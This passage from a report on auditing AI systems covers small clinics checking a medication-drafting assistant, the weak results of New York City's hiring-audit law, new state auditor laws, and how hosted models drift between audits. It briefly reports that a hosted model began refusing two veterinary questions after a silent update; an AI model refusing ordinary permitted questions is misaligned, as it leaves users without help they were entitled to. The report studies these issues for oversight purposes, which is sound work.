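Another limit of the study applies to both advanced models and small applications. Stein and colleagues recorded who audits in each industry but did not measure whether the audits worked. They assumed that an arrangement tends to work when it suits the conditions of its industry, and nine cases are too few to test that assumption.

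A pattern in the historical cases may still help small deployers. In aviation, medical products and other fields, public bodies first gained experience through continued access to companies' information, then wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. A drug regulator could do the same by auditing a few medication assistants itself and publishing the test cases and grading rules. Later auditors would then have a procedure to follow, and the clinics could hold them to it.

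### Should the clinics use their own staff, outsiders or both?

Large organisations often have an internal audit department, which examines how the rest of the organisation works and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares three ways to staff one. In-house auditors know how the work is done in practice, can follow up on repairs and do not have to send sensitive data elsewhere, but outsiders may not trust an organisation to audit itself. An outside provider starts quickly and brings tested methods, but needs the most data and may not notice when a safeguard is documented but not followed. In a shared arrangement, an employee is responsible for the audit plan and outside specialists carry out parts of it.

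According to the paper, the shared arrangement carries the least risk overall. Its main drawback is that each side may assume the other has checked something. The arrangement can also change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

These ratings are the judgement of people writing for the largest AI companies, which have excellent engineers but may lack auditing experience. The clinics have neither engineers nor auditors, but they do have clinicians. Sharing the work suits them because an outsider can supply the sampling plan and the statistics while clinical staff supply the medical judgement. The outsider might not need to see names, so the clinics could remove identifying details before handing over a sample, although a long list of medicines can sometimes still identify someone in a small town.

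Restricting the auditor's access too much weakens the audit. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, it relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. An auditor who only interviewed the clinics' nurses would have the same problem. The nurses might all say truthfully that they check every draft, but the auditor would need the records to find out that they spend 20 seconds on each.

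If the clinics can afford only one outside task, they should pay for a check of real replies and leave the policy documents for later. The internal-audit paper rates governance reviews as the least costly kind, since they consist largely of interviews and documents, but it also cites a case where documentation was not enough. Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it failed to fix known weaknesses in its software, and intruders used them in 2017.

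The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends three layers of responsibility: the staff who use a tool, a risk team that monitors it, and internal auditors who verify the results. Five clinics can't staff three teams, but their nurses could be the first layer, the practice manager could track problems, and someone from outside could verify the results. The clinics could find a more independent grader cheaply by trading with a neighbouring practice, with each side's pharmacist grading the other side's replies. Two colleagues who grade each other may be too polite, so somebody else should regrade a sample of their work.

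### How can small deployers stretch their resources?

The developer could give each customer a **test kit** of invented patients, questions and correct answers, along with a program that runs them. One kit would serve every customer, and a nurse could run it in an afternoon. But the developer would be writing the test for its own product, so it could leave out questions the product gets wrong or tune the assistant until it passes these cases. Manheim and colleagues describe how knowing the questions can invalidate a test even if nobody trains a model on them.

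A kit can also miss faults in the parts of the system it bypasses. For example, if it supplies each invented patient's complete list of medicines, it won't reveal that the clinics' record system exports only the ten most recent. The clinics should therefore enter the test patients in a test copy of their record system and use the summaries it produces. They should also add about 30 cases that the firm has never seen, drawn from their own near misses. With those additions, a kit can find faults cheaply, but a pass doesn't establish that real patients receive safe replies.

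Practices that use the same assistant could divide the testing and pool the results. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals that generate portal messages use only their record supplier's tool, so one set of tests could help many of them. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes building on the existing network of hospitals in its quality-improvement registries. The association hopes to lead this work, and its plan doesn't yet show that pooled testing prevents harm.

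Pooling results makes rare errors easier to rule out. Suppose 20 practices each grade 150 randomly chosen drafts and none finds a serious error. Together they have 3,000 clean drafts, so they can be 95% confident that the average error rate is below about 0.1%. But one practice's rate could still be well above the average, since from its own 150 drafts it can conclude only that its rate is below about 2%.

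Suppose that one practice's record system drops old prescriptions, so that 5% of its drafts contain a serious error. This raises the average across all 20 practices by only a quarter of a percentage point. The practice's own sample would probably contain seven or eight errors, which would stand out if the group reported results for each practice but not in a total of 3,000. Shared testing should therefore cover the model and prompts that the practices have in common, and each practice should check its own records and routines.

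A health authority or an association of practices could run a regional assurance service, with a small team that visits its members. The figures for hospital systems make this look promising, although money may explain part of their lead. Capacity is a more immediate worry, because two specialists who each work 1,600 hours a year would have 32 hours for each of 100 practices, less than the 55 hours that the grading alone would take. The team could still write the criteria, draw the samples and check the analysis while practice staff did most of the grading. Because it would see many practices, it could also notice when all those with a particular record system have the same fault.

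A team like this may grow too close to the practices that fund it, or to a supplier whose product it recommended. An authority can limit this risk by having different people advise on purchases and conduct audits, and by publishing summaries of the findings.

**Public funding.** Nong and colleagues call for programmes that give hospitals technical support, tools and education. Taxpayers could reasonably object to paying for quality control that the seller owes its customers. To meet this objection, each firm that sells medication assistants could pay a levy into a fund, which a public body would use to appoint auditors. The firms would then pay for the audits without choosing the auditors. Small firms would probably pass the levy on in their prices, so a flat charge could drive some out of the market. A charge in proportion to sales would be easier for them to bear.

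A deployer with few resources could reserve full audits for high-stakes uses. Hospitals with at least one use of AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses that Richwine and colleagues asked about. If each use needed 55 hours of grading, a hospital with the average number of uses would spend more than 500 hours on grading alone. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) favour evaluation in proportion to risk in a science advisory on heart and stroke care. At the clinics, software that predicts missed appointments could get a short check, and the medication assistant a full audit.

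The sorting can go wrong because the person who decides that a tool is low-risk may also be the person who would have to pay for its audit. Staff also find new uses for tools, as when nurses start asking a program that polishes their wording whether a dose looks right. Even a modest tool can harm some patients more than others. If the appointment software leads staff to double-book patients who miss visits because they have no car, those patients will wait longest when they do come. A one-page description of each tool, its users and the worst plausible error would let an outsider review the sorting in an hour or two. The clinics should give a full audit to any tool whose output could change someone's treatment, even if a human approves that output.

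### A division of tasks for the clinics

The five clinics could combine these measures. Suppose ten groups of practices that use the firm's assistant form an association, and it hires the outside reviewer, perhaps from a university's pharmacy department. The firm provides information but does not help choose the reviewer.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Test the fine-tuned model and supply the test kit, prompts and search logs | Software firm |
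| Define a serious error and choose the comparisons before anyone sees the data | Outside reviewer, with advice from pharmacists and patients |
| Run the kit through the clinics' own record system and add hidden cases | Practice manager and a nurse |
| Draw a random sample of 1,100 messages and remove names | Practice manager, following the reviewer's written procedure |
| Grade the drafts and the replies that nurses sent | Pharmacist from a neighbouring practice |
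| Regrade a sample and write the report | Outside reviewer |
| Decide whether to continue, restrict or stop using the assistant | The clinics' medical director, in writing |
| Investigate faults that appear at several practices | Public authority |

The reviewer's regrading discourages the pharmacist from grading leniently. If at least 1% of the drafts the pharmacist passed contain a serious error, the reviewer will probably find one by rereading 300 of them, which takes 15 hours. She should also watch the practice manager draw the sample, or check it against the message log, because a manager who left out the messages from one chaotic week could make the assistant look much safer than it is.

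In this example, the reviewer charges €1,000 a day. She spends ten days on work that serves all ten groups, such as setting the criteria and examining the firm, and four days on each group's own replies.

| Cost to the clinics | Alone | Sharing with nine other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, test cases and examination of the firm | €10,000 | €1,000 |
| Reviewer's work on the clinics' own replies | €4,000 | €4,000 |
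| Pharmacist's grading of drafts, 55 hours | €3,300 | €3,300 |
| Total | €17,300 | €8,300 |

Sharing the audit cuts its cost by about half. The saving can't reach nine-tenths because someone still has to read the replies that the clinics' own patients received. Grading the edited replies as well as the drafts would add hours, but fewer than 55 if nurses send many drafts unchanged.

If €8,300 is still too much, the clinics can make the audit smaller by limiting what the assistant does. It could draft replies about opening hours and refill status, while nurses answer questions about doses and drug interactions without it. A wrong opening time wastes a patient's morning, and the clinics can afford to check for that kind of error themselves.

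## What have laws requiring audits achieved so far?

New York City was the first place in the world to make companies audit commercial AI tools, and the results so far are poor. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. Few employers have published one, most of the published audits lack data on some applicants, and researchers still can't tell whether the law reduces discrimination. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that depend on a recognised profession of AI auditors, which New York never had.

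### What does New York City require?

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must make sure it has been audited within the past year. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be headquartered there. A vendor may still commission an audit and offer it to customers.

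The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to be independent. An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. The employer chooses the auditor.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance and explain how to ask for an alternative, although it doesn't have to offer one. Violations cost between $500 and $1,500 a day.

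Small employers can share an audit. Suppose the clinics were in New York and used software to rank 60 applicants a year for nursing jobs. That is too few people to compare racial groups usefully, so the clinics could rely on an audit that pools data from many employers, as long as they gave the auditor their own records. Sharing would keep the cost down, but if the pool contained 6,000 applicants, only 1% of the data would come from the clinics, and readers would learn almost nothing about the clinics' hiring from the published figures.

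### How does the impact ratio work?

The law's measure is the *impact ratio*. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group.

Suppose a tool assesses 200 men and 200 women, and selects 60 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. US agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This *four-fifths rule* is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't set it or any other ratio as a minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has met its duty under the city's law and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

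The ratio doesn't show how much of the gap could be due to chance. A tool that selects 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women also scores 0.67. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.95. With 20 in each, it runs from about 0.2 to 2, so the tool might favour women. The rule doesn't require auditors to report an interval. It lets them leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But in one of the rule's examples, with 168 applicants, a group of four men is just large enough to count, and one man's score can change that group's rate by 25 percentage points.

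When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. That count may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20 people, no woman gets an interview.

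The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Software that chose candidates at random would usually score close to 1.0 when the groups are large. The required calculations don't cover age, disability, or people whom the job advertisement discouraged from applying.

Lawmakers who want audits in other fields could not copy this measure without changing it. In the earlier clinic audit example, whether the ratio looks alarming depends on which outcome the auditor counts.

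| Outcome | Patients on more than ten medicines | Other patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply contains a serious error | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.0 |
| Reply contains no serious error | 95.1% | 98.4% | 0.97 |

An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the rate of safe replies would pass an assistant that endangers one group three times as often as the other.

### How many employers published an audit?

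For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search employers' websites for audits, as a job seeker might. The students searched 391 employers' sites in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The team chose most of the employers from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

The team found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through an average of 19 pages. The documents that students did find were in page footers, lists of frequently asked questions and drop-down menus.

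These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such software or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider finds no posted audit and can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law. The team could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that didn't.

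A longer search found more audits, but its results were similar. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching between July 2023 and November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software falls under the law. Of 25 reports from 2023, they found a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year while a tool remains in use.

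The law has had some good effects. One employer told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which could protect applicants if the tools were biased. Some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed said the law had led their clients to document their AI systems for the first time or to discuss responsible use more widely. The law also gave researchers a public set of audits to criticise. None of this shows that hiring became fairer, and with so few audits to compare, a change in discrimination would be very hard to detect.

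### What did the published audits contain?

The published results look more reassuring when one counts individual impact ratios than when one counts audits. Wright and colleagues examined 386 impact ratios and found that 2% to 4% were below 0.8 (the paper's figures differ slightly). Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they examined. These findings are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios, 23 in one of the city's examples. If 3% of ratios were below 0.8 and they were scattered at random, about half of all audits of that size would contain at least one.

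Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the employer lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it lacked this data for most of them. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 250, or 16%, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.67 to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the women's rate would be 90 ÷ 250, or 36%, which is higher than the men's.

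Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit gave the number of people with missing data. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants.

The rule allows an audit to use *test data* instead of real hiring records when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one of them, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. That audit couldn't detect bias in the tool, because the tool didn't produce the scores.

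Employers' results can also be hard to tell apart. Several companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue published results that seemed to partly overlap, all in audits by DCI Consulting Group. Pooling data from several employers is legal and could explain the overlap, but a job seeker who reads one company's audit may be looking at figures from several others.

### Why were the results so weak?

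Three problems have probably limited what the law has achieved. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers them, which helps explain why so few audits exist. Auditors struggle to get data, which helps explain why those audits reveal so little. The city has rarely enforced the rules, and this allowed both problems to continue. No study has measured how much each problem contributed.

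The 2023 rule narrowed "substantially assist" to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the software's score 45% of the weight and the interview 40% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but reverses the weights does not. An applicant could hardly find out which weighting an employer uses.

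Groves and colleagues studied 46 public comments on the draft rule and found that vendors lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil-society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, contacted employers for a study by Wright and colleagues, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some of the 23 may well have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check.

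Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue under federal or state discrimination law, and a successful lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which at $1,500 a day come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then decided not to publish the results. If employers mainly publish favourable results, the public audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

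Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about how audits worked in practice. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often controls the data. Auditors therefore had to negotiate with a company that had no legal duty to help them, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes blocked access to the data.

Employers' records were often poor too. One client had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. Some auditors inferred race or sex from names, although the city prohibits this. Such guesses can produce a false gap between groups in the audit results or hide a real one.

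Auditors also have wide freedom in choosing data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor may leave out certain periods if the published summary discloses the choice. The rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the system, what further evidence to collect or how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's data that give excellent results.

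The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which was published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

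The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the comparison measures how carefully the department read those documents, not how many other employers failed to publish a required audit. The 17 potential problems, which are not proven violations, concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

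The city relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because a nurse whose application fails usually doesn't know whether software ranked her, much less how heavily the employer weighed the ranking. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024. They also wrote that the law doesn't let the department investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, however, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller thought the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. Either way, the department can read employers' public websites without any special power.

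Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and monitor the yearly deadlines. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

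Those refusals matter because the planned improvements will mostly affect employers that already publish audits. An employer that has declared itself exempt will remain hard to find. If the city examines published audits more strictly but doesn't question exemptions, publishing an audit could become riskier than not publishing one.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers submit every audit to a public agency, which would keep them all on one website and preserve old versions. They had seen employers and auditors replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A central collection would make audits easier to find and compare. It would not reveal employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, unless the law also required employers claiming an exemption to register the tool and explain why it is exempt.

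The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and public report on how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study could supply some of the evidence that Local Law 144 has failed to produce. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells companies to expect tougher enforcement from the department generally. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, and the department has more funding and staff. The additional staff would help only if some of them examine hiring tools.

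### Can states create an auditing profession?

In New York, the people who perform these audits don't agree on what an auditor is. Groves and colleagues found four kinds of service under Local Law 144: preparing a company for an audit, performing the audit, advising on fixing problems, and certifying that someone else's audit was sound. Some firms combined several. Some interviewees thought an auditor should never give advice, while others thought working closely with a client produced better data and therefore a better audit. In US financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

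A few employers let another of their own departments perform the audit and called it independent. The city's 2023 rule appears to forbid this, since the auditor may not have an employment relationship with the employer. These cases suggest that defining independence achieves little unless someone checks who did the audit.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to regulate AI auditors in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

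According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a state agency will convene working groups under SB 813 to develop standards and procedures for the verification organisations. AB 1405 prohibits anyone who isn't on the registry from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition is an advocacy group whose members testified at hearings on the California bills, so its optimism about them is unsurprising.

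According to these two sources, the California laws regulate auditors but don't require the maker or user of a small application to commission an audit. The clinics and their software firm could therefore choose whether to have one, unless another law or a contract required it. Any auditor they hired would have to register.

Registration could help or hinder a small deployer in California. It would give the clinics a list of candidates who had promised to meet the state's standards, which is better than relying on a consultancy's website. But if the state defines an AI audit broadly, the university pharmacist they wanted to hire as an outside reviewer might have to register before examining 1,100 messages, and she might turn the work down if registration is expensive or slow. The state could avoid this with a cheaper procedure for people who examine one small application.

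From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, to have an independent audit every year. The law also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results, both weak points in New York. It doesn't require the clinics' small firm to audit a medication assistant. Even if a covered developer had made the clinics' base model, the audit would probably do little for the clinics, because the law focuses on catastrophic risks. An auditor could find the developer's precautions against those risks adequate without testing the model's advice about warfarin.

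Virginia's legislators have moved more cautiously. They used HB 797 to ask a state commission to investigate whether and how to license AI auditors, and a licensing bill could follow in 2027. A licence would normally be a stronger safeguard than registration if the state tested applicants' skills before granting it.

None of these laws immediately supplies people who can do the audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), Bramwell complains that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) had already described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Legislators can reply that a legal requirement creates demand, which gives people a reason to train as auditors. Local Law 144 did create a small market for auditors, though Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 firms behind the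 reports they collected. The poor quality of many audits shows that demand alone doesn't produce good work.

A shared method may be even harder to create than a profession. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff miss. But to be effective, their tests have to measure what the assessors intend, which remains notoriously difficult. Assessors also have to anticipate how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

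Some of this is easier for a narrow application. The clinics know that their assistant answers medication questions, and pharmacists largely agree on which drug combinations are dangerous. A state could therefore begin with standard tests for a few common uses, such as drafting medication advice or ranking job applicants, and require auditors to run them on real records. Even an independent auditor would then fail to meet the standard if she submitted randomly generated scores.

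## How long does an audit result stay true?

An audit result has no fixed lifetime. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year, but a company that hosts an AI model can change or retire it with a few weeks' notice or none. An organisation that runs a copy of the model on its own server avoids that problem, but its patients, records and working habits still change.

The most direct evidence on hosted models comes from *Auditing a Moving Target*, in which Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich ran the same fairness audit three times over 13 months.

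### The same audit, three times

Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each model read the same short pitch for a language-learning tool, with varying founder names and universities, and decided whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, including French, Han Chinese and Latinx. Half of the profiles named Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest named a less prestigious university in the same country.

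Pairing each of the 36 names with each of the six universities gave 216 founders. For each pitch, each model assessed every founder 25 times, which took 5,400 calls (separate requests to the model). Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, a third round tested six models on the original pitch and five new pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls.

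By the second round, Facchini could no longer test three of the four original models under the same name and through the same route. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under a name whose date identified one fixed version. In both years it funded every founder but gave more to those from the prestigious universities. The average gap was €16,950 in 2025 and €12,966 in 2026. Facchini reports such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 conventionally counts as small. By this measure, the gap fell by about a fifth, from 0.47 to 0.37, and was 0.38 five weeks later.

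Some other preferences changed more. In 2025, founders with French names received larger investments than those with White American names (d = 0.30), but this advantage had disappeared a year later. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank by 60%, and the one for having studied in Britain by 79%.

### Did GPT-4.1 really change?

The preferences probably changed between the two years, although the evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any one preference. Facchini measured nine effects of a founder's gender, origin and education. Together, they differed between the years by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005).

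If every answer counts as independent, the decline in the university preference is also significant (p = 0.029 after correction for nine comparisons). But answers about the same name tend to be similar, so Facchini ran a stricter test based on the 36 names. None of the nine changes was significant on that test after correction. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.18 or more in the university preference, so it could easily have missed a real change of 0.10.

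The cause is unknown. The prompts were identical in both years, so a change in wording can't explain the result. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model, or it may have served a different model under the same name. Facchini's 2025 records don't show which model answered, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

The gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster, nearly doubling in five weeks from €36,709 to about €71,000, and this change passed the stricter test. Facchini repeated each test only once, which isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic changed something or the model's results vary that much from one run to the next. If they do vary that much, the first figure was much less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggested. An auditor can guard against this by running the test on several days before reporting a number.

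The study is also a weaker test of its own theory than its size suggests. Facchini put the hypotheses about drift into their current form only after collecting the first two rounds of data, and openly presents those rounds as a consistency check. The hypotheses predict that results will differ but not in which direction, and with thousands of calls per model even small differences become detectable, so finding some difference is not a demanding test. Only one model was available for a second audit under its old name.

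Other studies make such changes more plausible. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a hosted model behaved differently in August than in June, although its version was supposedly fixed. One component of its bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. An auditor who tracked a single summary score could have missed these changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

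The best-known earlier finding comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested whether two versions of GPT-4 could tell if each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March 2023 version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, and since half were prime, it did little better than guessing. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step. Over the same months, GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. An auditor therefore can't assume that an update makes a model better, or that two models from one company will change in the same direction.

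### Version drift and product drift

Facchini describes one way a hosted model can change after an audit, *version drift*, in which the name still refers to the same model but the host changes how it is delivered, for example through new safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. For a patient-facing product, such a change could matter even if the medical facts in its answers stay correct. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* warns that a model's tone, how it describes risks and how readily it escalates a safety concern can all change after a hospital has approved it.

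In *product drift*, a model's name starts referring to a different model or stops working. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after it released the older model. Google announced the switch in its changelog but not in the model's answers. A deployer that never reads the changelog could keep citing an audit of a model it no longer uses.

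A model's successor can have the same bias in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from prestigious universities 7 percentage points more often than others. Among the founders it funded, those from prestigious universities received €30,435 more on average. With its 2026 successor, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to €9,403. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would report that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds, even though many more founders from ordinary universities were now getting nothing while their rivals got funded.

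The choice of measure can also make a shrinking gap look like a growing one. Between Mistral's 2025 and 2026 models, Cohen's d rose from 0.23 to 0.51, but the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The newer model's amounts varied much less, so a smaller gap produced a larger d. An auditor who compares two years should report the gap in euros as well as the standardised figure.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of replacing a model, because Facchini tested the old and new DeepSeek and Mistral models a year apart. Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day. Their overall patterns clearly differed, but the difference in university preference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

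Hosts give deployers little time to prepare. Facchini read the public documents of six companies and found that they promise zero to six months' notice for regular models.

| Host | Notice promised before retirement | What happened to the model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Three months' notice that GPT-4.1 will shut down in January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Three months' notice before Mistral Large 2411 retired |
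| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1, first tested in 2026, was still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 left the shared service in May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About three and a half months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Both companies make these promises in documentation they can edit at any time. None of the standard contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, though a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. The notice periods apply to retiring a model. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure also changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates for these changes.

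### Can a bias outlast the evidence for it?

In Facchini's *theory of evidence anchoring*, whether an old audit result can still serve as evidence depends on where the audited property lies and who controls changes to the model. The property may belong to one model, like an unusual fault in a single release, or to a whole class of models that learned from similar text. Either the organisation accountable for the system or another company may control the model.

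The theory implies that an audit result can become outdated while the bias it documented remains. This can happen when a whole class of models shares a bias, but the audit covers only one model, which another company controls. That company can replace the model without removing the bias, and the audit result then no longer describes the model in use.

The results support the first half of this claim. In all 16 tests on the original pitch, across five developers, the model favoured founders from prestigious universities. When Facchini varied the business, the preference appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini suggests that models learn the preference from text about how investors have behaved, but did not test this explanation. Facchini also does not claim that the preference is unfair, since a prestigious degree might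 predict business success.

Facchini proposes two remedies. Regulators could have auditors test a developer's successive models for the same bias, so that the conclusion does not depend on any one model. Regulators could also require hosts to announce changes, keep fixed versions stable and state in every response which model produced it.

The first remedy would help an auditor decide what to look for, but the auditor would still have to test the model in use. On the original pitch, the preference ranged from d = 0.17 to 0.88, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed none when the founder was selling energy-saving technology. A fund that wants to know whether its tool treats applicants acceptably needs the figure for that tool. With the second remedy, the fund would know when its figure was out of date, but someone would still have to pay for a new test.

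Facchini tested only one of the theory's four combinations of property and control, but the theory remains a useful way to read an audit report. The finding that the model favours graduates of famous universities was still true of GPT-4.1 a year later, but the size of that preference was no longer €16,950.

### What changes when the weights stay on your own server?

Facchini's argument doesn't apply to an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself, because no outside company can replace its copy. But many domain-specific applications run on a host's online service, where the host controls how the model runs even if a developer has fine-tuned it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked hosted models that predict a property of materials. Over 18 months, their average error varied by up to 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for fine-tuned GPT models. Some of this variation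 may have been random, but fine-tuning did not make the results stable. The study suggests using frozen open weights for work that needs long-term stability, such as submissions to a regulator.

An auditor who tests an open-weight model through one host can't assume that the results hold for another. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes how hosts of the same model may accept different lengths of text, add different safety filters or store the weights at lower precision to save money.

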